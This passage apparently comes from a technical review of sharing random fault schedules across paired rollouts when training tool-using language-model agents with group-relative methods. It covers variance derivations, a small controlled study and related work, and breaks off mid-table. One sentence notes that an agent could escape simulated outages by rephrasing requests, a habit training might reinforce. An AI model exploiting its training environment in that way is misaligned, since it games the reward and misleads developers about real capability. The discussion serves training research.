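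In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) matched draws by giving each decision its own random number stream and each simulated person a fixed place in that stream. They compared this with the usual practice of reusing one seed for a single central stream, and calculated how many fewer runs their method would need for the same precision.

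| Simulation | Small or recent change | Large or older change |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing maternal deaths (10% or 90% coverage) | 38-fold fewer | 3-fold fewer |
| Vaccination in an epidemic (5% or 90% coverage) | Over 10-fold fewer | About 20% fewer |
| HIV infections averted (after 5 or 50 years) | 24-fold fewer | 1.4-fold fewer |

The benefit was large when the two scenarios stayed similar and small once the change had affected most of the population. Agent rollouts can diverge in the same way. If two rollouts soon work on different records, they share few events, and matching the draws for those events can't remove much of the luck from the comparison.

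### What belongs in an agent's event key

Sakib's key contains the tool, the resource and the repeat count. Without the resource, a lookup would be identified only by its order among the rollout's lookups, and an extra lookup of another record would shift the draws again. Without the count, a retry would get the same draw as the failed call, so a temporary error would never go away. The grader has a separate key for each rollout, so its errors don't depend on how many calls the agent made.

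The key excludes free text, such as a search query or the stated reason for a refund. If free text were included, two rollouts that made the same request in different words would get unrelated draws. An agent could also escape an outage by rephrasing its request, and training would reinforce that habit. Needlessly changing the arguments after a temporary error was already a common mistake in *AgentRobustBench*.

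Leaving out the text also causes a problem, because little except the count then identifies a search. The first search in each rollout gets the same draw, even if the two agents are looking for different things. Buffalo and colleagues discuss a similar choice for infections in a clinic. A modeler can attach the draw to a patient's second appointment of the day, regardless of who treats the patient, or to the meeting between that patient and a particular nurse. Both options are coherent, but they define "the same event" differently, so software cannot choose between them automatically.

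Buffalo and colleagues also warn against keys that contain anything the compared runs may have changed earlier, such as the number of infections so far. For an agent, this rules out keys that include the position of the call or the time on the clock. The repeat count is a compromise, because an agent that has already looked at an order once, perhaps without needing to, will use the second draw where its sibling uses the first.

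Sakib's method matches the random draws across rollouts, but the same draw can affect each rollout differently. A stale read does no harm if the agent hasn't changed the record, and a rate limit only matters if the agent calls again before it expires. The method also requires control over the draws, which a trainer has in a simulator but not on the live web.

### Shared seeds in a simulated economy

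A shared seed can still help without event keys if it determines something important early on. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, studied an economy in which a government and 100 households learn their behavior. Sharma trained one version that allowed the government to pay a universal basic income and one that did not, using the same 22 seeds for each, or 44 runs per objective. The correlation ρ between the two outcomes for the same seed ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for economic output and wealth inequality.

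When the government's objective combined output with equality, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. The 95% confidence interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027 with the paired analysis, and −0.097 to +0.018 when the same runs were treated as independent. Only the paired interval excludes zero. If both versions have similar variance and their outcomes have correlation ρ, r paired runs give about the same precision as r/(1−ρ) independent ones, which is ten times as many when ρ is 0.9. If the correlation is negative, pairing gives less precision than independent runs.

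Sharma suggests that each seed steers training towards one of a few tax regimes, and that adding basic income then changes the result only slightly. Consistent with this, output with and without basic income usually differed by less than 15% of the typical difference between seeds. But in the epidemic models, the correlation from a shared central stream faded after the runs first differed. A tool agent's faults are more like the epidemic case, since they can occur at any call and a shared start doesn't determine the rest of the rollout.

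### Fixed scenarios and branching rollouts

Researchers used common random numbers to train policies long before language-model agents existed. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) draws a set of *scenarios* in advance, each consisting of a starting state and a list of random numbers, and tests every candidate policy on the same set. The average score is then a deterministic function of the policy, so ordinary optimization methods can search for its maximum. Using 30 scenarios, Ng and Jordan trained policies to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometer away. Each of ten trained policies had a median riding distance between 0.995 and 1.07 kilometers, while earlier policies took winding routes of about 7 kilometers.

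The search may find a policy that suits only those scenarios. Ng and Jordan construct an extreme case with infinitely many actions, each of which loses on a different half of the possible draws. For any finite set of scenarios, some action wins in all of them, although it will lose half the time on new draws. With a finite number of actions and a sufficiently simple class of policies, a moderate number of scenarios prevents this. A language model is far from a simple class of policies, so it could overfit a small fixed set of schedules. Sakib's paired runs draw a new schedule for every group, 2,400 in total. They reuse schedules only for evaluation, where every checkpoint is tested on the same ones and no policy trains on them.

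Ng and Jordan also tested making the meaning of a draw depend on the exact state and action. In a small grid world where 20% of moves went in a random direction, they scrambled each random number differently for each combination of position and move, and the policies they found were slightly worse. Event keys for agents carry a similar risk, because the more detail a key contains, the fewer events two rollouts share. Buffalo and colleagues note that a sufficiently detailed key amounts to using independent seeds.

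*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses common random numbers within a rollout, in a method called "vine". The method runs the policy, selects some of the states it reached, and tries several actions from each. A short rollout follows each action, and all rollouts from the same state use the same sequence of random numbers. Because these rollouts share an identical past, comparing them isolates the effect of one action more directly than comparing complete rollouts. The method requires a simulator that can return to a saved state, which for a tool agent would mean restoring every file and database record as well as the conversation.

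PEGASUS uses a fixed number of draws per step, which keeps two policies aligned in time. For a tool agent, a step is a call, so this would bring back the shifted draws from the first table. PEGASUS and the vine method use shared draws to compare the values of policies or actions. But a group-relative update multiplies each reward by its rollout's score (the gradient of its log-probability), so making reward differences less noisy doesn't guarantee a less noisy gradient.

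## When a shared schedule lowers gradient variance and when it raises it

Pairing cuts the variance of the difference between two siblings' rewards from 2(σ²_env + σ²_pol) to 2σ²_pol, but Sakib shows that the gradient can become noisier at the same time.

### A habit that has no effect

Pairing does help with the useless habit of listing all open tickets before starting. When four of eight rollouts contain the habit, it gets credit or blame by chance in 59% of groups with a shared schedule, compared with 72% without one. The 59% is the average of 48% under mild conditions and 70% under harsh ones. The rollouts with and without the habit differ by two or more successes in 16% of groups, down from 28%. The remaining credit and blame come from randomness in policy sampling, which rollouts in a group do not share.

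Pairing also reduces the habit's random drift. The drift's variance per group is proportional to the variance of rewards within the group, which pairing multiplies by 1 − λ = 0.625.

This calculation assumes that the habit is unrelated to the reward. For behavior that affects success, pairing can increase the noise.

### Why the reward differences don't settle it

With mean-centered advantages, the gradient estimate from one group can be written as a sum over pairs of rollouts:

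$$g = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i<j}(R_i - R_j)(S_i - S_j)$$

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) identifies GRPO's gradient as a U-statistic, an average over pairs or larger subsets of a sample.

Sharing a schedule makes the factor R_i − R_j less variable in each term, but the variance of the sum also depends on how the terms vary together. A group of eight rollouts contains 28 pairs. If each rollout has its own schedule, a fault in one rollout affects only the seven pairs that include it, whereas a shared fault can change all 28 at once.

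### An exact condition for grading errors

Sakib withdrew an early claim that pairing reduces gradient variance in general, and replaced it with an exact condition for one kind of noise, in which the grader rejects a correct result with probability q and never accepts a wrong one. Let $r_i$ be 1 if rollout i is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $Z_i$ be 1 if the grader works and 0 if it makes an error. The observed reward is $R_i = Z_i r_i$. Each rollout has its own $Z_i$ under separate schedules, while all rollouts have the same Z under a shared schedule.

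Subtracting the mean score from each score has the same effect as subtracting the mean reward from each reward, so

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i R_i\,(S_i - \bar S).$$

Write $c_i = r_i(S_i - \bar S)/G$ for the contribution of rollout i under a perfect grader, which is zero if the rollout is wrong. The two designs then give

$$g_{\text{indep}} = \sum_i Z_i\,c_i \qquad\qquad g_{\text{paired}} = Z\sum_i c_i.$$

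Now hold the rollouts fixed and let only the grader's errors vary. Each Z has variance q(1−q). For a vector such as the gradient, "variance" here means the sum of the variances of all its coordinates. The errors therefore add

$$q(1-q)\sum_i \lVert c_i\rVert^2 \;\text{ (separate)} \qquad\qquad q(1-q)\,\Big\lVert \sum_i c_i\Big\rVert^2 \;\text{ (shared)}.$$

Averaged over the errors, both gradients equal (1−q) times the sum of the $c_i$, so policy sampling adds the same variance to each. The difference between the designs is therefore

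$$\mathrm{Var}(g_{\text{paired}}) - \mathrm{Var}(g_{\text{indep}}) = q(1-q)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\Big\lVert \sum_i c_i\Big\rVert^2 - \sum_i \lVert c_i\rVert^2\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the squared length of the whole group's gradient under a perfect grader, and the second is the sum of the squared lengths of the separate contributions. Pairing lowers the variance exactly when the first term is smaller on average. When the first term is expanded, its squared lengths cancel against the second term, leaving only the dot products between different contributions. Pairing therefore lowers the variance if the contributions from correct rollouts tend to point in opposing directions, and raises it if they tend to point in the same direction. The error rate changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

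When every rollout in a group is correct, a shared error does no harm. Eight rejections produce the same zero update as eight acceptances, because every score equals the group mean. With separate errors at q = 0.10, 57% of these groups receive mixed scores, and the resulting updates are pure noise. A shared schedule can therefore never increase the variance from such groups.

### Orthogonal scores

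Groups with some failures depend on the geometry of the scores. Suppose first that the scores of different rollouts are orthogonal, meaning that their dot products are zero, and that all have length s. Independent random vectors with millions of coordinates come close to this. For a group with k correct rollouts, the two terms are

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i c_i\Big\rVert^2 = \frac{s^2\,k\,(G-k)}{G^3} \qquad\qquad \sum_i \lVert c_i\rVert^2 = \frac{s^2\,k\,(G-1)}{G^3}.$$

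Pairing multiplies the variance from grading errors by (G−k)/(G−1), which is 1 when only one rollout is correct (k = 1) and less than 1 when two or more are. The variance falls because subtracting the mean score gives any two rollouts' scores a slightly negative dot product, −s²/G, even though the original scores were unrelated.

### One parameter, one direction

In Sakib's counterexample, a one-parameter policy chooses action a = 0 or a = 1 with equal probability, and its score is a − ½. Action 1 is always correct and action 0 always wrong, so the true reward is r = a. The group size is eight and the grader's error rate is 0.1.

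| | Separate errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference between two rewards | 0.495 | 0.450 |
| Variance of the gradient | 0.0026 | 0.0058 |

Pairing makes the reward differences 9% less variable and the gradient 2.2 times as variable. (With standardized advantages, the gradient's variance rises 2.8-fold.)

Here there is only one parameter, and every correct rollout pushes it up. In a group with four correct rollouts, each contributes 1/16 to the gradient, for a total of 1/4. With separate errors, one rejection removes a quarter of the gradient. A shared error removes all of it, which leaves the group with no gradient one time in ten. Errors are equally common in both designs, but only separate errors average out within the group.

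The table shows how pairing changes the variance from grading errors in a group of eight under the two geometries.

| Correct rollouts | Orthogonal scores | One parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 2 | × 0.86 | × 2 |
| 4 | × 0.57 | × 4 |
| 6 | × 0.29 | × 6 |
| 8 | eliminated | none in either design |

The extra variance in the one-parameter example is fairly harmless. Each group's gradient either favors the correct action or is zero, so the errors change the length of the step but not its direction. In a batch of 24 such groups, the update typically deviates from its average by 8% with pairing and by 5% without it.

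### Which geometry is more realistic

A language model's scores probably combine both cases. Suppose that the scores of correct and incorrect rollouts differ by a common vector of length d, and that every rollout also has its own part of length s, orthogonal to everything else. Putting this into the condition shows that, for groups with at least two correct rollouts, pairing lowers the variance if

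$$s^2 > \frac{(G-k)^2}{G}\,d^2.$$

For pairing to lower gradient variance in a group of eight, s² must exceed 4.5d² when two rollouts are correct, 2d² when four are, and 0.5d² when six are, so pairing becomes more favorable as the agent improves. Long rollouts may meet this condition easily, because many of their tokens have little to do with success and add mainly to the individual part.

One measurement casts doubt on the assumption that the individual parts are orthogonal. Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics and recorded each rollout's contribution to the gradient in selected layers. In groups of two, four and eight, the contributions had an effective rank of about 2, meaning they lay mostly along two directions. Eight orthogonal contributions of equal length would have an effective rank of 8. Either the rollouts' scores overlap heavily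 or a few large ones dominate the group. But a low rank doesn't show that pairing would hurt, because contributions along two directions can still oppose each other. Sakib computed both sides of the condition for a tool-using agent and found that it held at every checkpoint.

### Tool faults

There is no comparably simple formula for tool faults. A grading error changes only the reward, but a tool fault also changes what the model writes next, which in turn changes the score.

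Pairing can raise gradient variance here too, as it does for the agent that picks a thorough or a hasty strategy with equal probability. Sharing the faults lowers the variance of reward differences by 26%, from 0.49 to 0.36, but for groups of eight it raises the variance of the gradient with respect to the choice of strategy by 46%, from 0.0066 to 0.0097.

When each rollout has its own faults, most groups contain some rollouts that met a failure and some that did not, and their effects partly offset each other. A shared schedule gives the whole group the same conditions, so the group's update favors thoroughness if all calls work and haste if a later call fails. The average push towards haste then takes about 21 groups to exceed the random drift, compared with 14 under separate faults. In this example, a shared schedule can reverse the direction of a group's update, which the shared grading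 error could not do.

The choice of strategy is only one direction in a model with millions of parameters. Suppose the policy also has useless habits, each controlled by a separate parameter and present in half the rollouts, independently of the strategy. Pairing reduces the gradient variance for each habit by 26%. Two such habits are enough to outweigh the increase for the strategy and lower the total variance of the gradient, but the gradient for the strategy, which is what matters to the developer, is still noisier than before.

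### Groups that teach nothing

A shared schedule gives more groups equal rewards, so they produce no update. In the running example, nearly nine in ten of these groups had mild conditions, and all eight rollouts succeeded. Losing the updates from these mild groups matters little, because with separate schedules some rollouts would have met harsh conditions and failed, and the trainer would have reinforced the successful rollouts for having working tools.

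Most of the other silent groups are harsh ones in which every rollout failed. If an outage made the task impossible, the group should contribute no gradient, though the trainer has still spent compute on eight rollouts. If the task was only difficult, the group has no successful rollout that could teach the policy to cope with the fault. Sakib notes that we can't tell from the number of silent groups whether the missing comparisons would have been useful.

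A group whose rollouts all receive the same reward contributes no gradient. With mean-centered advantages, having more of these groups doesn't change the average update, but it leaves fewer groups to produce it. The updates from groups with mixed rewards must therefore be larger, by a factor of about 1.3 in the running example, which adds to the variation from group to group.

### Fewer schedules in each batch

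Pairing also cuts the number of schedules in a batch of B groups from B × G to B, or from 192 to 24 in Sakib's runs. Suppose 1% of schedules contain some rare fault. Both designs average about two rollouts with the fault per batch, but the chance that a batch contains it at all is 85% with separate schedules and 21% with shared ones. When a shared schedule contains the fault, all eight rollouts in the group encounter it, so the trainer can compare different responses to it, but the policy gets no practice with the fault in the roughly four fifths of paired batches that lack it.

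The mix of conditions also varies more from batch to batch in paired batches. In the running example, the share of rollouts under harsh schedules typically differs from one half by 10 percentage points in a paired batch and by 3.6 points in an independent one. A paired batch with many harsh schedules will push the policy toward behavior that suits them, and the next batch may push it the other way.

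Using more groups with fewer rollouts each would restore some of this variety while keeping the total number of rollouts the same. But with mean-centered advantages, smaller groups shrink the average update and are more likely to have the same reward for every rollout.

### What pairing leaves in place

Policy sampling still contributes 0.15 to the reward variance in the running example. For mean-centered and leave-one-out advantages, the expected gradient also stays the same, including any bias towards haste.

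Pairing also doesn't correct errors that already affect the whole group. Whether or not rollouts share a schedule, a grader with a wrong reference answer penalizes every correct rollout, and a checker that rejects a valid date format penalizes every rollout that uses it.

### Sharing randomness inside the grader or the model

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) deliberately adds randomness to grading. Another language model grades the policy's answers against a list of criteria, and each training step omits a random 30% or 50% of the criteria so that the policy can't keep exploiting the same one. All rollouts of a prompt share the reduced list because, according to the paper, comparing answers graded on different lists would be meaningless. With mean-centered advantages, separate lists would give the same average update but noisier comparisons. The main experiments compare dropout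 with the full list, so they don't measure the benefit of sharing the reduced list.

A trainer can even share the randomness of token sampling if the tokens are not the actions it is training. *CORD* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does this with diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a response in any order. The language model stays fixed, and a small policy learns to choose the order by drawing 24 numbers once per rollout. Siblings draw different numbers but share the random draws used to pick tokens. The paper proves that the leave-one-out gradient stays unbiased and that reward differences become less variable. Like Sakib's general result, the proof does not guarantee that the gradient's variance falls.

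*Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) also uses the term common random numbers, but its sibling rollouts don't share any randomness. Each rollout switches off its own random set of the model's internal units, and the trainer reuses that set only to compute the same rollout's update. The model reasons in hidden states instead of text, and without these random sets its rollouts would be identical. Sharing one set across the group would therefore remove the differences GRPO learns from.

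## A controlled training study of paired rollouts

Whether pairing lowers gradient variance depends on how the scores of real rollouts relate to one another, so theory alone can't be used to predict whether it will help a particular agent. Sakib set criteria for success in advance, then trained copies of one small model with either paired or independent rollouts. Pairing made the rewards and gradients less noisy, but it did not meet either criterion for faster learning.

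### The agent and its tasks

The agent was Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, and training adjusted only about 34 million added weights. It worked in the simulated back office from the earlier sections. Each task is a customer's message with one to three requests, such as cancelling a paid order and refunding it. Of the agent's thirteen tools, five read records, six change them, one waits for a rate limit to pass and one ends the task. A grader then compares the final database with the correct one, field by field. The agent can make seven calls plus two for every change the task requires, with a maximum of 21, which limits retries. A scripted agent solved the tasks in 6.6 calls on average when the tools worked.

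For each of two kinds of noise, Sakib trained three agents with paired rollouts and three with independent ones. In the first kind, 25% of eligible tool calls had faults. Nearly half of these faults were errors that a retry could fix, and the rest were rate limits, stale reads, shortened lists and outages. In the second kind, the tools worked but the grader rejected 10% of correct results. Two reference agents trained without noise. Each run had 19,200 rollouts, from 100 steps of 24 groups with eight rollouts each. Paired and independent runs with the same seed received the same tasks in the same order.

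Every 20 steps, each agent attempted 64 validation tasks. The main measure was the average success rate over the six points of the resulting learning curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, with half weight for the first and last points. It counted true successes, even for agents that trained on false grades. Pairing passed only if it raised this average by at least 0.03, the difference was positive for every seed, and the final test did not contradict the result.

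Sakib froze this protocol on 8 September 2026, before thirteen of the fourteen runs. The other run, the paired run with seed 0 under tool faults, was a pilot that the protocol disclosed. Sakib already knew the pilot's validation curve when setting the threshold for a secondary measure, and had seen results on the final test tasks during calibration. The final test is therefore not a fully independent confirmation.

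### Calibrating the environment

The first version of the environment matched faults by call position. Its luck share was 0.03, although Sakib had predicted at least 0.15, and one of its tools rejected numeric postal codes. The second version assigned faults by request and limited the number of calls. The final version, made after an outside review, identified requests by tool and resource and gave each evaluation task its own schedules.

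These changes fixed real defects, but Sakib also calibrated the fault mixture so that luck would matter. The study therefore doesn't show how much luck an ordinary tool environment contains. With a luck share of 0.03, pairing would lower the variance of reward differences by only 3%.

### What pairing did to the rewards

In the final environment, the luck share under tool faults rose from 0.33–0.38 before training to 0.44–0.53 after. It probably rose because training removes many of the agent's own mistakes, so faults cause more of the failures that remain. The luck share rose even further, to 0.54 and 0.63, for the reference agents, which had never trained with faults. This is consistent with the explanation.

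Under grading errors, 2,080 of the 3,726 all-correct groups in the independent runs (55.8%) received mixed grades, close to the 57.0% that the formula for independent errors predicts. None of the 3,989 all-correct groups in the paired runs received mixed grades, which confirms that the software shared the schedules correctly.

Under tool faults, 52 to 54% of groups had equal rewards with pairing, compared with about 13% without. Sakib's counts of all-correct groups separate these groups into those that always succeeded and those that always failed. In the paired runs, about 30% of all groups succeeded in every rollout and about 22% failed in every one, whereas only 4 to 5% failed in every rollout in the independent runs. Pairing therefore removed many comparisons that came from luck, but it also left more than a fifth of the groups without a success to learn from.

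### Learning with tool faults

The final test used 200 tasks, each under four schedules with the same 25% fault rate as in training.

| Measure | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning curve, paired | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Learning curve, independent | 0.587 | 0.623 | 0.567 | 0.592 |
| Difference in learning curve | +0.054 | −0.002 | +0.059 | +0.037 |
| Final success, paired | 65.4% | 64.1% | 71.0% | 66.8% |
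| Final success, independent | 61.4% | 63.1% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| Difference in final success (points) | +4.0 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +5.1 |

Paired agents did better on the final test with every seed, and their learning curves were higher on average by more than the required 0.03. But the learning-curve difference for seed 1 was slightly negative, so the result did not meet the criterion. Without the pilot and its partner run, the average learning-curve difference would have been 0.0285, also below 0.03.

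Agents trained without faults averaged 56.4% on this test across two runs (58.2% and 54.6%). When the tools worked, these agents scored 89.9%, compared with 87.8% for the paired agents and 86.5% for the independent ones.

Sakib registered two more tests for the agents trained with faults. In the recovery test, the first attempt at every change fails and a retry can succeed. The other test uses two fault types that never occurred in training: changes that go through although the tool reports a timeout, and records with a missing field. It checks whether paired agents generalize worse because they trained on fewer schedules.

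| Measure | Rule for passing | Paired minus independent | Interval | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning curve, tool faults | At least +0.03, every seed positive | +0.037 | −0.004 to +0.078 | No |
| Learning curve, grading errors | At least +0.03, every seed positive | +0.003 | −0.029 to +0.033 | No |
| Recovery, steps 40 to 80 | At least +5 points, every seed positive | +5.4 points | −1.0 to +12.2 | Yes |
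| New fault types | Lower bound above −3 points | +2.3 points | −0.4 to +5.2 | Yes |

The interval for new fault types is a 90% interval, and the others are 95% intervals. The recovery result passed even though its interval includes zero, because its rule used only the point estimates. By the end of training, the paired agents' lead in recovery had shrunk to 3.5 points (72.2% against 68.7%), and with seed 1 the paired agent was 9.5 points behind. The reference agents scored 56.8%.

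The result for new fault types makes a large loss of generality unlikely, at least for these two faults. Both resemble the training faults in that a careful agent can check the record again, so the result might differ for a rarer or stranger fault.

### Learning with grading errors

Sakib had predicted that pairing would also raise the learning curve by at least 0.03 under grading errors, but the three differences were +0.001, +0.020 and −0.013. On the final test without faults, paired agents succeeded in 89.4% of episodes, independent agents in 88.0% and the reference agents in 89.9%.

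A 10% grader error rate may have been too low to leave pairing much to improve. The learning curves averaged 0.862 for the independent agents and 0.878 for the reference agents, whose grader never made an error. To pass, the paired agents would have had to learn faster than agents trained without noise. The seed-0 pair ran on a different type of accelerator, so this comparison mixes hardware. Without that pair, the independent agents averaged 0.848, and the paired agents would still have had to match training without errors.

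### Measuring the gradient's variance

To measure gradient noise directly, Sakib froze the model at eight checkpoints: the untrained model, five from the paired run with seed 1, and two from the pilot. For tool faults, Sakib ran eight rollouts of each of 16 tasks under each of eight schedules. Paired groups used rollouts from one schedule, and independent groups used rollouts from randomly chosen schedules. For grading errors, Sakib took one group of eight rollouts on each of 64 tasks and calculated the effect of every possible pattern of errors.

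Pairing lowered the variance of the mean-centered gradient at all eight checkpoints, by 40 to 63% under tool faults and by 21 to 30% under grading errors. The table gives the paired variance as a fraction of the independent variance for the untrained model and the run with seed 1.

| Quantity | Untrained | Step 40 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward differences, tool faults | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
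| Mean-centered gradient, tool faults | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Trainer's weighted gradient, tool faults | 0.65 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Mean-centered gradient, grading errors | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Trainer's weighted gradient, grading errors | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

The reduction under grading errors was smaller because those errors caused only 29 to 37% of the gradient variance. Policy sampling and differences between tasks caused the rest. Pairing removed about three quarters of the variance caused by grading errors.

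The measurements also help show which geometry is realistic. In the exact condition for grading errors, pairing helps when the ratio of the first term to the second is below 1. This ratio was 0.275 for the untrained model and 0.197 at step 100 of the run with seed 1. Given the success rates in these samples, orthogonal scores of equal length would produce ratios of at most 0.26 and 0.16, while the one-parameter counterexample has a ratio of 3.6. This agent's scores were much closer to the orthogonal case than to the counterexample, though not quite orthogonal.

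These fractions have no error bars, and the groups under tool faults reuse the same 1,024 rollouts many times. Every trained checkpoint comes from a paired run with tool faults rather than grading errors, so the probe can't explain why the two kinds of noise led to different learning results.

### Why lower variance didn't bring clearly faster learning

The run with seed 1 is the clearest example of lower gradient variance without better learning. At step 100, its paired gradient had 0.37 times the variance of the independent one, a reduction that would take 2.7 times as many groups to achieve without pairing. Yet the learning curve for seed 1 was no higher with pairing than without it.

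One reason may be that the measured variance sums the noise over 34 million parameters, most of which may hardly affect success. The total can then fall while the gradient for the behavior that matters gets noisier, as in the example of the thorough and hasty strategies. The probe can't rule this out, because it can barely detect the direction of the true gradient. The untrained model's 128 paired groups had a variance of about 63,000, so noise alone would give their average gradient a length of roughly √(63,000/128) ≈ 22, close to the measured length of 22.9.

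The trainer also standardized the advantages, rather than only mean-centering them, and multiplied each rollout's contribution by an importance weight. This weight corrects for differences between the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients. In the probe's samples, the nonzero weights averaged only 0.33 to 0.48, and 4 to 7% of rollouts had a weight of zero. Weights that vary between rollouts can add noise that a shared schedule doesn't remove. For this weighted gradient, the benefit of pairing under tool faults was much less consistent, and at step 40 pairing slightly increased the variance. Even this version leaves out the optimizer, which rescales the gradient before updating the model. Sakib didn't test standardization and weighting separately, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

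Variance doesn't fully determine learning, even in much simpler problems. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compared two baselines that gave gradients with exactly the same variance. Every run with the higher baseline reached the best policy, though sometimes slowly, while the learning curves with the lower baseline looked qualitatively different. The baseline affected how strongly an early success committed the policy to one action, which the variance doesn't measure.

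### What three seeds can show

If pairing had no effect and each seed were equally likely to favor either design, all three final differences would favor pairing one time in eight. The differences average 5.1 points with a standard deviation of 4.7, which gives a 95% t-interval from −6.6 to +16.7 points. So the final test is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or moderate harm.

Sakib's intervals for the learning curves come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws seeds and tasks from those in the study. With only three seeds, a bootstrap tends to understate how much results would vary across new seeds. A t-interval for the learning-curve difference under tool faults would run from about −0.05 to +0.12, wider than the bootstrap interval in the table. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how the error rates of both methods depend on the number of seeds,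 and warns that these rates become inaccurate when the data violate a test's assumptions.

If the true gain were 5 points and varied between seeds as much as it did here, a t-test on three pairs would detect it only about one time in five, and reaching an 80% chance would take about nine pairs. Even if pairing raised the learning curve by 0.037 on average, three seeds with this much variation would pass the registered rule only about half the time. Failing the rule is therefore weak evidence that pairing doesn't work.

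Results in the study also varied for reasons other than pairing. Sakib repeated one paired run under grading errors with the same seed and data on another type of accelerator, and its learning curve averaged 0.902 instead of 0.852. That gap is larger than the average effect of pairing under either kind of noise. The two reference runs differed by 0.03. Under tool faults, the paired and independent agents with seed 0 scored 57% and 50% on validation before any training, when they were still the same model. This chance difference accounts for about 0.007 of the paired agent's 0.054 lead.

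A larger final test would reduce the sampling error from the choice of tasks, but not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured that variation by repeating a fine-tuning recipe with only the seed changed, and found it was about twice as large as the sampling error that evaluations usually report.

The study also covers only one small model, one synthetic environment and 100 training steps. Sakib had registered further experiments with other noise levels, training without outages, blocking baselines, different normalization and an external benchmark, but didn't run them. A longer run could give the lower variance more time to improve performance, or let both designs reach the same performance.

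### Tests in other settings

No independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. Some trainers already share part of the environment within a group but don't measure the effect. For example, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) gives the simulated user the same personality in every rollout of a GRPO group, so that no rollout loses reward merely because its user was impatient.

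*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit outside language models. Its method takes an observed trajectory, estimates what would have happened if the agent had acted differently under the same environment noise, and uses the returns from these alternatives as the baseline. The method was tested on the browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti and ducks under birds, with 15 training runs per method. Agents collided with 3.3% of obstacles when the alternatives shared the noise and 7.3% when each had its own. Results also varied much more between runs with separate noise (±14.2 points) than with shared noise (±0.4). If these figures are standard deviations, one or two failed runs could explain most of the gap, and shared noise may have helped mainly by preventing such failures.

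The game suits pairing because the obstacles appear regardless of what the agent does. Kim and colleagues prove that sharing the noise lowers gradient variance if luck varies enough relative to its interaction with the agent's actions. For groups of eight, their condition requires the standard deviation of luck to be at least about 4.5 times that of the interaction. The condition can't hold for an agent with only pass-or-fail rewards if some of its attempts succeed under every schedule. The reward of such an attempt doesn't change with luck, so its distance from the average reward varies exactly as much as luck does. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and pairing still lowered the variance for Sakib's agent.

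Results from Leduc, a simplified poker game, are mixed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCC*, compared the available actions in a hand using either the same cards or separately drawn ones. Across 100,000 comparisons, sharing the cards cut the variance of the difference between two actions' returns by 56%. They then trained policies and measured how much an ideal opponent could win against them (lower is better). In a test with three seeds, independent cards did better every time, at 2.11 to 2.12 against 2.13 to 2.19. In another test with five seeds, shared cards did better, at 0.118 against 0.172.

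Hu and colleagues also found that the least noisy reward differences don't always give the least noisy gradient. When players had three actions, the variance of reward differences was 18.2 if rollouts shared both the initial deal and the later cards, and 25.3 if they shared only the later cards. But gradient noise was higher with full sharing (0.092) than with partial sharing (0.078). With more than two actions, some pairs of returns have more weight in the gradient than others, and full sharing reduced noise in pairs that mattered less to the update.

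## Blocking and noise-aware baselines

A trainer can split a group of rollouts into subsets that each share a schedule, instead of using one schedule for the whole group or a separate one for every rollout. Rollouts are then compared only within their subset. This is an example of *blocking*, a general statistical method that compares only units that met the same conditions.

Ronald Fisher developed blocking in the 1920s at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. Soil varies across a field, so a variety of wheat may yield more only because it grew on a better patch. Fisher divided the field into blocks of neighboring plots and planted every variety once in each block, in a randomly chosen plot. Rich soil then raises all yields in a block by about the same amount, which cancels when varieties are compared within the block.

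In 1978, Lee Schruben and Barry Margolin applied blocking to simulation experiments, where a set of random numbers takes the place of a patch of soil. All designs simulated with the same numbers form one block. For experiments with two blocks, they proposed using 1 − u in the second block wherever the first used the draw u, so that bad luck in one block tends to be offset by good luck in the other.

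Group-relative training already uses the prompt as a block. It compares each rollout only with other rollouts from the same prompt, so a rollout gets no credit for an easy prompt. Rollouts that also share a schedule form a finer block within the prompt. The policy's token sampling corresponds to Fisher's random assignment, because it determines which behavior each rollout tries.

### Subtracting each schedule's own mean

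Suppose a group of eight rollouts in the running example is split evenly between two schedules. Three of the four rollouts succeed under the mild schedule, and one of the four succeeds under the harsh one. The trainer can subtract the mean of all eight rewards (0.5) or each schedule's own mean (0.75 and 0.25).

| Rollouts | Advantage with one mean | Advantage with own means |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, 3 successes | +0.50 | +0.25 |
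| Mild, 1 failure | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| Harsh, 1 success | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Harsh, 3 failures | −0.50 | −0.25 |

With one mean for all eight rollouts, the advantages sum to +1 over the four mild rollouts and −1 over the four harsh ones, so training reinforces whatever text the mild rollouts happen to have in common. With a separate mean for each condition, both sums are zero. The one harsh success gets three times as much credit as each mild success, and the one mild failure gets three times as much blame as each harsh failure.

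Smaller blocks also have fewer siblings to average, so their means are less accurate. With n rollouts per schedule, a leave-one-out advantage computed within the schedule has variance σ²_pol × n/(n−1). The table compares five ways of arranging eight rollouts in the running example.

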